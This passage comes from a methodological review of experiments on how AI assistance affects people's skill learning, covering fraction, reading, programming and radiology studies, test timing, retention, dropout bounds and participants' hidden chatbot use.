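| What the control group lost before the final test | Nothing | A panel of worked solutions | A panel of reading tips |
| Effect of AI on problems solved | −0.45 SD | −0.20 SD | −0.42 SD |
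| Effect of AI on skipping | More skipping | No significant difference | More skipping (8% against 1%) |

In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. But Liu and colleagues excluded some people from the analysis based on how they did on the practice problems, when the AI group still had the chatbot. This rule removed 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group. Someone who can't multiply fractions will probably fail the practice problems alone and be excluded, while the same person with a chatbot will probably get the answers right and stay in. The rule therefore left fewer people who were weak at fractions in the control group.

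How much this matters depends on how the excluded people would have done on the final problems. Putting them back under different assumptions gives:

| If the excluded people solved | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (left out, as published) | 57% | 74% | −17 points |
| 40% of the problems | 56% | 65% | −9 points |
| 20% of the problems | 56% | 60% | −4 points |
| None of the problems | 55% | 54% | +1 point |

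The published gap is about right if the excluded people were careless during practice but could have done as well as the rest, and far too big if most of them couldn't do fractions. The first experiment can't show which is true, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by giving everyone three short fraction problems before telling them their group, so exclusions no longer depended on whether people had the AI. Everyone saw worked solutions to these problems. The control group kept the solutions on a panel during practice and lost the panel when the AI group lost the chatbot. The effect shrank by more than half, to −0.20 SD, and the groups no longer differed significantly in how often they skipped problems. Among people who had solved all three baseline problems, the AI group solved 78% of the final problems and the control group 85% (p =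 0.03), again with no significant difference in skipping. Because the researchers changed both the exclusion rule and the panel, it is unclear which change reduced the effect.

The groups still received different instructions, which encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but told the AI group to use the chatbot however they liked, including to ask for answers. People who start by working carefully on paper may continue to do so, which could explain some of the gap.

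People who asked the chatbot directly for answers did worst in the final test. They also skipped more problems than people who had asked for hints, and did worse than they had on the baseline problems. The drop from baseline isn't evidence of deskilling, because the final test was harder. Each baseline problem had a single operation, such as ½ ÷ ¼, while two of the three final problems had two or three. The comparison with people who asked for hints is also weak, because people chose how to use the chatbot.

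The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. This time the instructions warned both groups that their panel would be missing for some questions. Liu and colleagues excluded 33 people who failed an attention check or the baseline question. Among the rest, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and the control group 89%. Any answer within five seconds counted as a skip, since that was too short to read the texts. To check that uneven exclusions had not caused the result, they also removed the two lowest-scoring people from the AI group, and the difference was still significant.

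The reading experiment is the most convincing of the three because the groups' experiences were most alike. But it is small, and a three-question test can't show whether people would have recovered. Liu and colleagues point out that people used the AI only briefly (the whole reading session took about 13 minutes) and took the test immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days or grows with regular use. They add that a chatbot that guided people instead of giving them answers might not have the same effect.

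When pay doesn't depend on correct answers, participants lose no money by skipping a problem. The experiments therefore show that people may do less without AI when they have just lost it and have little reason to try. They don't show whether students would give up in the same way on an important exam. Low effort is unlikely to explain every such result, though, because the Turkish students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did worse on exams that counted towards their grades.

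### Practised and new problems

The first problem in both of Liu and colleagues' final fraction tests, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also one of the practice problems. People in the control group had worked it out minutes earlier, while people in the AI group may have copied the answer. A third of the test therefore partly measured how well people remembered a particular problem. This makes the test sensitive to copying but a weaker measure of whether people had become better at fractions.

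Tests of learning usually need new problems, and researchers must decide how different to make them. Psychologists call it *near transfer* when people apply what they learned to problems much like those they practised, and *far transfer* when the problems are quite different. For tests of fact-checking, Trattner proposes three distances. Near claims share the practice claims' subject and type of evidence. Intermediate claims share the subject but need a different type of evidence, and far claims cover another subject but can be checked with the same strategy. For example, someone who practised on vitamin claims that cite a single study might then judge another such claim (near), a health claim based on a misleading chart (intermediate), or a political claim (far).

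How closely the test resembles the practice can decide the result. People can do well on a near test by memorising a procedure without understanding it. A very distant test may be so unrelated to the practice that neither group benefits, and the researchers will find no difference even if one group learned much more. The Turkish exam was a near test, so it mostly measured how well students could repeat what they had practised, not how well they understood the mathematics. Fan and colleagues, whose students wrote better essays with ChatGPT, found no difference in transfer, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026).

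A good test includes problems at more than one distance from the practice problems, with several at each distance. If 50 people all judge a single far-transfer claim, the result may depend on something odd about that claim, and recruiting another 50 people won't fix this. Trattner also recommends checking that no test claim merely rewords a practice claim.

### Notes, search engines and time

A test without AI may still allow other resources, such as a student's notes or a fact-checker's search engine. Trattner argues that researchers should state which resources people may use, because a test with sources and a test without them measure different abilities. Fact-checkers always look things up, so a closed-book test would be a strange way to judge them. But a calculator would defeat the purpose of a mental arithmetic test. Liu and colleagues banned calculators and discouraged their use by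 accepting answers only as fractions. The rules have to be the same for both groups.

Researchers also need to decide whether speed matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment with ordering puzzles, with 124 people. During the middle phase, some could buy hints from a simulated AI, at a low or a high price in points, and the others had no AI. In the last phase nobody had AI, and correct answers earned a slightly higher bonus than before. The groups placed equally many objects correctly, but people who had been able to buy hints at the low price took 112 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI.

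A researcher who recorded only accuracy would have concluded that cheap AI help did no harm. In a 20-minute test at the same speeds, the slower group would have finished about 11 puzzles and the faster group about 13, so the difference in speed would have appeared as a lower score. Slower work may mean that people hadn't learned the shortcuts that come with practice, or that they were being more careful. Speed matters a great deal for a doctor in an emergency department but hardly at all for a student writing an essay at home.

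A single total score can also hide losses in one part of a skill. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* had people recall a fact, interpret a figure, and explain the cause of a business problem as if answering their boss. Someone could recall the fact but be unable to explain the cause, which is the part the boss would want.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

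The experiment best known for its breakdown of sub-skills is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It examined what happens when programmers use AI for a job that requires something new to them. The 52 participants had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

After a short warm-up, everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. They had to write a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program ran, and a program that fetched records and handled missing ones. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. One group also had an AI assistant, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had known there would be a quiz, but the researchers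 had told them to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150.

The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. Shen and Tamkin tested several versions beforehand. In one trial, people scrolled between questions to work out answers from code in other questions, so Shen and Tamkin split the quiz into separate pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, partly because people with AI got through more tasks and therefore saw more of the library.

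People who had used the AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of 0.74 SD (p = 0.01). According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, they averaged 50% and the others 67%. The "17%" in the paper is the gap in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the other group's. The 4.15-point gap is slightly smaller, at 15% of the 27 points available. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference. Everyone with AI finished the second task and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, yet the group without AI learned more.

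Shen and Tamkin's quiz had three kinds of question, which tested finding errors in code (debugging), saying what a piece of code does, and explaining the ideas behind the Trio library. The AI group did worse on all three. The gap was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. A likely reason is that people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI, and had to fix them. Many of these errors were specific to Trio, which the quiz covered. Both groups had read code, which is probably why that skill differed least. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, and with 26 people in each group, the differences between question types are uncertain.

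They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
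| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% of people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. If these patterns caused the scores, AI would be harmless for people who use it to understand things and very harmful for people who use it to avoid understanding them. But people chose how to use the AI, and better programmers may ask better questions and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link. The 86% comes from two people and could easily be luck.

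Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, objected that the experiment's quiz had no questions on writing code, which is what AI helps with most, and so favoured people who had worked alone. Shen and Tamkin left such questions out so that people wouldn't lose marks for small syntax errors that an AI or a web search could fix. They mainly wanted to know whether programmers could supervise AI-written code, which depends more on reading and debugging. A code-writing test without AI might not have helped the AI group either, since they had written less code themselves. The objection makes more sense as a request for a test *with* the AI, in which people who are good at using it could show their skill.

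The newsletter also objects to the word "skill" for what people learn from a 35-minute tutorial. Shen and Tamkin accept that skills usually take months or years to form, and that people in an experiment have less reason to learn a library than people who need it for their jobs. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last, only that people can finish a job with AI and understand much less of it than people who did the same job without AI.

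### Testing with the AI as well

In a two-by-two design, researchers randomly assign each person to practise with or without AI, and separately to take the test with or without it. This covers all four combinations, whereas the swap in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* covered only two. He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Tool and Trainer?*, with 336 medical trainees who were new to reading scans at a teaching hospital in China.

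After a lecture on lung disease, the trainees watched a 25-minute video workshop about ten real cases. For half of the trainees, the video included an AI's analysis of each scan, which outlined the suspicious spot, estimated how likely it was to be cancer, and gave several measurements. All the trainees then judged whether 30 new scans showed cancer, some with the AI's analysis and some without it. Each of the four groups, defined by whether people had the AI's analysis in training and in the test, had 84 people.

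| Average share of scans judged correctly | Test without AI | Test with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Training without AI** | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| **Training with AI** | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The learning effect is the difference between the rows in the first column, +3.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.3). The availability effect, the difference between the columns, is 7.7 points for people trained without AI and 10.3 for people trained with it. Training with AI helped more when the AI was available in the test (5.8 points) than when it wasn't (3.2), so the trainees learned something about reading scans and possibly also about using this AI.

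These trainees gained from AI where the programmers and the fraction solvers lost, probably because the AI in the workshop showed them what to look for and they had no task to hand over to it. The example letters in the experiment by Lira and colleagues helped in much the same way. In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, He and colleagues gave some of them the AI for the first 15 scans and then took it away. On the remaining scans, these trainees did better than people who had never had it.

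Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed cancers from false alarms. Among trainees whose workshop had no AI, those who had it in the test were right more often when they diagnosed cancer, but the share of cancers they found was 8.3 percentage points lower than for those who never had the AI. A hospital might well prefer a few more false alarms to the additional missed cancers.

For some jobs, the test with AI is arguably the one that matters. If a radiologist will always have the AI, a hospital wants to know how well the two work together, and a test without it measures a situation that may never arise. Some people are also better than others at using AI, which only a test with AI can show. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports a correlation of −0.31 between players' scores with and without the AI in the board-game experiment. An employer who chose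 people by their assisted scores would therefore pick a rather different group than one who chose by their unassisted scores.

A high assisted score can come almost entirely from the AI. In the hospital experiment, the AI alone classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly (83.3%), slightly better than even the trainees who had it in both training and testing. Trattner notes that comparing people with and without a tool cannot show that the person and the tool together beat the tool alone. To show that, researchers also have to test the AI by itself.

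An assisted test can show whether people catch the AI's mistakes only if the AI makes some. The AI in the hospital experiment was wrong on five scans. Trainees rejected its wrong verdict about two-thirds of the time, whether they had trained with AI (65.5%) or without (66.7%). Training with AI made people less likely to reject its *correct* verdicts (15.5% against 22.8%). He and colleagues also report that AI-trained people overruled the AI's mistakes more often than those trained without it, in an analysis that counted the AI as diagnosing cancer only if it put the probability at 95% or more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cancer that the AI rated 90% likely then counts as an AI mistake, and a trainee who agreed with the AI counts as having overruled it.

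An assisted score also applies only to the AI that people used in the test. Better models have long since replaced GPT-4o, so a test of programmers working with it would show little about how they work today, while their understanding of Trio is as useful as it was. Companies also already collect plenty of information about assisted work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that records of how people use AI mostly show them applying abilities they already have, and that almost nothing at that scale shows whether they are forming new ones.

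For jobs where the AI is always present, the most informative test would give people the AI and include enough of its mistakes to show who notices them. Shen and Tamkin's programmers did not take such a test. Their lower debugging scores make it plausible that they would miss errors in AI-written code, but nobody has checked.

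## When to test

Shen and Tamkin's programmers took their quiz minutes after finishing their tasks, and the Turkish students sat each exam straight after practising for it. A test given that soon measures what people will forget within a week as well as what they will still know in a year. A programmer who reads that a command needs a certain keyword can repeat it five minutes later without having learned it in any useful sense.

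The delay before a test can change which group scores higher. *Video-Assisted Instruction Versus Simulation-Based Mastery Learning for Lumbar Puncture Skill Development* compares two ways of teaching undergraduates to draw fluid from the spine. Straight after training, students who learned from videos averaged 12.73 on a scale of technical skill, and those who practised on a simulator averaged 10.47. Two weeks later, the averages were 11.53 and 11.93. The later difference is too small to show that simulators teach better, but the video group had lost its lead. Such reversals can happen because people do better right after easy practice but remember more later after harder practice, as with the word lists in Wheeler's experiment. People don't normally improve just by waiting, though, so the simulator group's rise may have come partly from the first test, which gave everyone some extra practice.

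A gap can also shrink without reversing, which researchers call *fade-out*. In *Competency of novice anesthesia residents in performing trans thoracic echocardiography*, trainees who learned heart ultrasound on a simulator scored 2.8 points higher than a comparison group at the end of the course (25.28 against 22.44). Six months later they were 1.4 points ahead (22.68 against 21.32). Both groups had forgotten some of what they learned, but the simulator group had forgotten more.

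A delayed test is a better guide to what lasts, but in the meantime people forget, study the subject elsewhere and go back to using AI. If the comparison group also starts using chatbots, a gap that AI caused may disappear by the time researchers test people three months later.

Test conditions can also change between the early and delayed tests. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave programming students one of four short lessons on using chatbots. Students took the early tests at home, with chatbots available, and the delayed test about six weeks later, on paper in a supervised final exam. Scores could fall because students forgot the material or because they no longer had a chatbot. Researchers can still compare the four groups on the delayed test, because everyone took it under the same rules.

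### Three clocks

A phrase like "after four weeks" can refer to three different lengths of time:

- The *length of exposure* is how long people worked with the AI. Liu and colleagues found lower unassisted scores after sessions of 10 to 15 minutes.
- The *delay after removal*, which memory researchers call the retention interval, is the time between a person's last use of the AI and the test.
- The *recovery period* is the time over which researchers keep testing people to see whether a gap closes.

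To learn the effect of one of these factors, researchers have to vary it and hold the others fixed. For example, to find out whether a month of AI use does more harm than a day, they can randomly assign people to use AI for a month or a day, then test everyone a week after they stop.

A long period of AI use is easy to mistake for a long delay before testing. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, all 89 statistics students kept practising with an AI during the "seven-week retention period", though that phrase and the title suggest a long delay. One group answered questions that the AI adapted to their earlier answers, another answered a fixed series of questions, and a third asked the AI whatever they liked. Their adjusted averages on the final test were 78, 75 and 67, and only the difference between the adaptive and free-form groups was statistically significant.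 The experiment is evidence that having to answer questions helps people learn more than chatting does, but it can't show what students retain once they stop using the AI.

### A week later

Contractor and Reyes tested 211 undergraduates twice, under supervision both times. As soon as the study session ended, the students answered five questions unaided. About a week later, 204 of them returned and answered ten different questions, again unaided. Nobody had told them that the second session would include a test, and only 5% had looked up anything more about the topic.

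| | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without AI access | 56.3% | 49.5% |
| Effect of AI access, in percentage points | +6.7 | +5.1 |
| Effect of AI access, in SD | +0.27 | +0.27 |

About three-quarters of the gain lasted when measured in percentage points, but all of it did when measured in SDs. The SD of the scores fell from about 25 points to about 19, probably because luck matters less on the later test's ten questions than on the earlier test's five. Dividing the smaller gain by the smaller SD gave the same result in SDs. Researchers who follow an effect over time should keep the test the same length or report both measures. In this case, though, the estimates of the two gains are too imprecise to tell apart.

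Both gains were statistically significant in the July 2026 version of the paper (p = 0.034 and p = 0.027). But some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, because students with AI access broke the rules more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounted for at most about 2.2 of the 6.7 points. If it accounted for that much, the real gain was about 4.5 points at first and had not faded a week later.

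Graders scored the essays of students with AI access 0.17 SD higher overall than those of students without it. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the students who had had access scored 0.20 SD higher. Neither difference was significant. Graders also scored five separate qualities, and in the second essay the students who had had access did significantly better on two of them, style and relevance. With so many comparisons, this is only weak evidence that AI improved students' writing.

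The results were not what the researchers had predicted. In the plan they registered in April 2025, Contractor and Reyes expected AI to improve the first essay but to lower scores on both tests and make the second essay worse. Because they expected harm, they had little reason to search the data for a benefit, which makes the result more believable. However, they had planned to adjust only for the baseline score, and in the paper they also adjusted for the time slot and for other variables that a statistical procedure picked from a long list. According to the plan, they chose a week as a compromise between measuring lasting knowledge and keeping people in the experiment.

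How long the gains lasted seems to have depended on how students used the AI. Of those who used it, 32% mainly had it do the work for them. Their essays scored 0.54 SD above the control group's while they had the AI, but only 0.02 SD above a week later. Another 49% mainly used it to explain things, and their gain on the knowledge test fell from 0.44 SD to 0.29 SD. Students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, anyone judging by the first essays would have preferred having the AI do the work, even though that gain had nearly disappeared a week later.

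### A month or more later

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited much longer and found the opposite. He gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, randomly assigning them to use either ChatGPT or only traditional resources such as textbooks and search engines. After 45 days he gave them a surprise test of 20 questions.

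The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the traditional group 6.85, a difference of 0.68 SD (95% interval 0.24 to 1.12). Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, 43 of 60 in the ChatGPT group and 42 of 60 in the traditional group. Similar numbers were missing from each group, but nobody knows how those 35 students would have scored.

Study time, rather than the delay, may explain why Barcaui's result differs from Contractor and Reyes's. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups worked for about 33 minutes. Barcaui's students chose how long to prepare, and the ChatGPT group reported 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for the others. The simplest explanation is that the ChatGPT group learned less because they studied for little more than half as long. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 1.1 points to 0.65, but AI use itself affects study time, and the self-reported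 hours are rough.

Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, and plots two forgetting curves. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because nobody took a test when the two weeks ended. The curves start both groups at an assumed 100%. If the traditional group had instead scored 85% at the end of the two weeks and the ChatGPT group 71%, their scores 45 days later, 68.5% and 57.5%, would mean that both had kept about 81% of what they knew. The ChatGPT group would have learned less but forgotten at the same rate. A single delayed test can show that one group knows less, but not when the difference arose.

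In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had 31 students in China spend five days doing creative tasks with ChatGPT, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. Another 30 did the same tasks alone. Everyone worked unaided the day before the five days began, the day after they ended and about a month later. The ChatGPT group was far more creative while it had the tool, but its lead was mostly gone the day after. The researchers report no difference in creativity a month later, though one of their tables shows a significant lead for the ChatGPT group in novelty.

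The ChatGPT group's ideas had also become more alike, and this lasted. The researchers used a language model to score how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Before the experiment, both groups scored about 0.35. A month after it, the former ChatGPT users scored 0.39 and the others 0.33. The gap and the sample were both small, but the result suggests that one kind of effect can fade while another remains.

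### Repeated use over four weeks

In the misinformation study by Rani and colleagues, people judged news items on their own before and after talking to the AI, in sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. The second and third sessions therefore tested people two weeks after they had last used the AI and again minutes after they used it.

Between week 0 and week 4, accuracy just after using the AI fell by 15.3 points, while accuracy at the start of a session fell by 6.8 points, which was not a significant change. Rani and colleagues think people partly recovered between sessions and that short-term dependence or tiredness explains some of the drop. The scores at the start of each session are the better measure of long-term ability, and they provide little evidence for the warning in the paper's abstract that AI may eventually make people worse at detecting misinformation.

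The drop occurred almost entirely on fake items. People did not get more of the real items right, as they would have if they had simply become readier to believe everything. So they seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, at least for a few minutes. Boredom from repeating the task a third time could have the same effect, as could harder fakes in the last session. The study had no comparison group that could rule these out.

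### Every test is also practice

Anyone who wants to track recovery has to keep testing people, and every unassisted test gives them practice at working alone. For the AI group it may be the first such practice in weeks. The tests can therefore close the gap that they are supposed to measure. Here are some invented scores from three months after the AI was withdrawn:

| | Took a test every month | Took only this test |
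|---|---|---|
| AI group | 60 | 52 |
| Comparison group | 62 | 60 |
| Gap | −2 | −8 |

Monthly testing raised the AI group's score by 8 points and the comparison group's by 2. A researcher who tested everyone monthly would report that the gap between the groups had almost closed. Most people don't take monthly tests after they stop using a tool, so 8 points would be a better estimate of the gap for them.

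One solution is to randomly assign people to different delays, so that each person takes only one test after the exposure phase. This keeps earlier tests from affecting the scores, but it needs many participants and can't show how any individual changed. Another is to test most people repeatedly but give a randomly chosen group only the last test, as in the right-hand column above. The difference between the columns shows how much the repeated testing contributed.

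Researchers with access to a learning platform can spread the questions out instead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from adaptive mathematics software in which about 1 in 30 questions was added to check students' retention. The software placed these questions at random, regardless of its estimate of how well a student knew the material. Students had no fixed test to prepare for, and the added questions gave them only a little extra practice. Such questions measure unassisted performance only if students answer them under supervision.

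### Analysing a baseline, a post-test and a follow-up

With three unassisted tests, researchers usually ask whether the groups differed in how much they changed during the exposure phase, and whether they differed in how much they changed afterwards. Mara, Cribbie and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Model for Evaluating Change in Randomized Pretest, Posttest, Follow-Up Designs*, recommend a different method for each. As before, A and C are the averages of the AI and comparison groups, 1 is the baseline and 3 the post-test. The follow-up is 4:

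effect at the post-test = (A₃ − C₃) − b × (A₁ − C₁)

change in the gap afterwards = (A₄ − A₃) − (C₄ − C₃)

The first formula, covariance adjustment, suits the baseline because random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups. By the post-test, the groups also differ because one has used the AI. Adjusting for post-test scores would bring back Lord's paradox, so Mara and colleagues compare raw changes in score for the later period. In their simulations with 500 people, the model combining both methods detected a real difference in the later change about 68% of the time, compared with about 57% for an earlier model.

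The second formula shows whether a gap closed, but not how. In this invented example, the AI group starts 7 points behind at the post-test:

| | Post-test | Follow-up, if the AI group recovers | Follow-up, if the lead fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 55 | 61 | 53 |
| Comparison group | 62 | 62 | 54 |
| Gap | −7 | −1 | −1 |

The formula gives +6 in both cases, but in one the AI group caught up, while in the other the comparison group forgot most of what had put it ahead. A teacher would draw different lessons from the two cases, so researchers should report each group's averages as well as the gap.

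If a gap remains at the follow-up, researchers can find out how hard it is to close by giving a randomly chosen half of each group a short session of unaided practice and then testing everyone again. Suppose the AI group is 8 points behind among people who had no extra practice, but only 2 points behind among those who practised for an hour. Most of the gap was then rustiness, or something people could learn quickly, and an employer could address it with occasional refreshers. If the gap is 8 points either way, the AI group is missing something that takes longer to learn. The test must leave the comparison group room to improve, or the gap will seem to close simply because that group has reached the maximum score.

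Medical training shows why refreshers matter. *Effectiveness and sustainability of neonatal resuscitation training programs* reviews courses that teach health workers to revive newborn babies. About 70% of the studies that measured skills within six months of training found them still above the pre-training level, compared with about 55% of those that measured them after more than a year. Skills declined substantially in five studies where health workers received no refresher training or other continuing support.

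### A schedule for six months

A study of, say, 800 people could combine these ideas. Half would practise with AI and half without. Within each half, researchers would randomly assign 100 people to each of three test dates after the exposure phase and another 100 to all three.

| Date | What happens | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Everyone takes the baseline test. Researchers then assign the groups and test dates. | People can't adjust their effort to a group they don't yet know about. |
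| Weeks 1–8 | Both groups practise, one of them with AI. | Habits of relying on AI need longer than a single session to form. |
| Week 8, two days after the last session | Unassisted test | People have got over losing the AI and are no longer tired from practising, but have had little time to forget or study. |
| Week 12 | Unassisted test | After a month, what was only fresh in the mind has mostly gone. |
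| Week 24 | Unassisted test | Four months is long enough to show whether a gap persists in ordinary life. |
| Week 25 | A random half of those who took the week-24 test practise unaided for an hour. | Everyone's score from the previous week shows how large the gap was before the practice. |
| Week 26 | Everyone who took the week-24 test takes another. | After a week, the practice session is no longer fresh in people's minds. |

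Researchers should use several versions of the test, equally hard and equally long, and rotate them across the test dates. They should keep the rules about notes, time and supervision the same throughout.

Even 800 people is a small sample for this design. If baseline scores correlate at 0.6 with later test scores, comparing 100 people with 100 others gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.32 SD. A comparison on a single test date would almost certainly detect an effect as large as Barcaui's, but could easily miss one the size of Contractor and Reyes's.

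The researchers can't keep people from using AI between weeks 8 and 24, and a result from people who had promised to avoid it would apply to few others. It makes more sense to ask people at each test how much they have used AI since the last one, and to interpret the late scores as the effect of eight weeks of practice with AI followed by ordinary life.

A team that can run only one test after the exposure phase should probably run it about a month later. The test would show whether the AI group ended up behind but, as in Barcaui's study, not whether that group had learned less or forgotten more.

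## Dropout, excluded participants and hidden AI use

In a six-month study, some people will miss the later tests, some will break the rules, and the researchers will probably remove a few others. Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. If different sorts of people leave each group, or if the comparison group also uses AI, the final scores are no longer a fair comparison of learning with and without AI.

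### When more people leave one group

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials in which pupils revised for GCSE science (exams taken in England at about 16) either with an AI tutoring platform called Medly or in their usual way. Of the 929 pupils who took the baseline test, 644 took the final one. The comparison group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the AI group 27.7%. The trial understated the tutor's effect if the extra pupils who left the comparison group were weak at science, because their absence raised that group's average, and overstated it if they were strong pupils who saw no point in another test.

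Researchers can't recover the missing scores, but they can sometimes work out how much difference they could make. Take an invented study with 100 people in each group, in which 90 of the comparison group and 80 of the AI group return for the final test. The averages are 62 and 55, and the SD is 15. Suppose that being in the AI group makes some people leave but never makes anyone stay. Then the comparison group's 90 returners include about 80 people who would have come back from either group, and 10 who would have left if they had been in the AI group. A fair comparison would remove those 10, or 11% of the 90, but nobody knows who they are. Researchers therefore try the two most extreme possibilities, removing the 11% with the highest scores and then the 11% with the lowest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the results are:

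| Comparison group | Its average | Learning effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who returned | 62.0 | −7.0 |
| Without the top 11% | 58.8 | −3.8 |
| Without the bottom 11% | 65.2 | −10.2 |

These *trimming bounds* are often called Lee bounds, after the economist David Lee. Here the AI group learned less at both ends of the range, though how much less is uncertain. The range describes only people who would have returned whichever group they were in, and it doesn't include sampling error.

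The bounds widen quickly as the gap in return rates grows. If 90% of the comparison group returns, they are:

| Share of the AI group that returns | Effect could be higher or lower by |
|---|---|
| 88% | 0.05 SD |
| 85% | 0.12 SD |
| 80% | 0.21 SD |
| 70% | 0.38 SD |

The loss in the Turkish mathematics experiment was about 0.2 SD. If return rates were 90% and 80%, the bounds on an effect of that size would run from a loss of 0.41 SD to a tiny gain, too wide to show its direction. Bounds are useful when the gap in return rates is a few percentage points or the effect is large. In the GCSE trials, more of the AI group returned, so that group is trimmed, by about 7.6%. The reported gain of 0.33 SD then becomes a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 SD. The AI group stays ahead, but with sampling error added, the lower figure could be close to zero.

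Equal dropout can mislead too. The AI group might lose ten people who find it unpleasant to work without the tool, while the comparison group loses ten who are bored because they already know the material. Trimming would change nothing because the return rates match. Trattner warns that similar return rates don't mean the missing people were similar, and recommends testing how conclusions change under different assumptions about the missing scores.

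In Barcaui's experiment with Brazilian business students, about 30% of each group missed the delayed test. Among the students who took it, the ChatGPT users scored 1.1 points out of 10 lower than the other group. To cancel that gap, the missing ChatGPT users would have had to score about 2.7 points higher than the missing students from the other group. Dropout could have distorted the size of the gap, but it is unlikely to have created it.

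It is much better to keep people in the study. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, let them choose a convenient time for the second, and sent reminders. Almost all of them came back.

### Removing people after practice has begun

Researchers often exclude people who fail an attention check, answer too fast or seem to have cheated. If they apply these rules after practice begins, the AI may affect who gets excluded. Someone doing dull problems by hand may lose concentration and fail a check that she would have passed with a chatbot doing the work. The first fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues is an extreme case, in which they excluded far more of the control group than of the AI group.

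Excluding participants who break the rules has the same problem. In the Argentine experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, the researchers suspected 13% of the no-AI group of using AI (15% of the more educated participants and 11% of the less educated). Excluding them would have made that group slightly less educated without changing the AI group, which was allowed to use AI. The researchers kept them in.

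Some studies leave many participants out of their analysis. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes an experiment at the Technical University of Munich that randomly assigned 452 programming students to a chatbot that gave hints, to ordinary ChatGPT or to no AI, and analysed 275 of them. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the final analysis left out 26.7% of one group and 26.2% of the other. Those rates did not differ significantly, but similar rates don't show that the students excluded from each group were similar.

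Researchers can avoid most of this by basing exclusions on baseline scores, as in the GRE experiment. If they need a rule that uses later data, they should write it down in advance and report the results with and without it.

### Using AI when told not to

Many of these experiments recruit paid participants on websites such as Prolific, who work unsupervised. Estimates of how many of them use a chatbot vary widely. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions to studies. Workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of workers had used it for at least one study. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

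That 1% is an average over all kinds of study, whether or not they banned AI, and it leaves out other chatbots. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, as many learning experiments are. Workers also ran little risk of losing pay for breaking a ban. In the 60 submissions where the researchers could see that the instructions had banned AI and a payment decision had been made, every worker was paid.

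Single studies tend to find more hidden AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed about 50 people each from Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk about drones, and flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk. According to the blog post *skill tax of ai coding*, Shen and Tamkin found people in the no-AI group secretly using AI during their pilot studies.

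Students also hide their AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites surveys designed to make cheating easier to admit, in which 20% to 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat. It also cites a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

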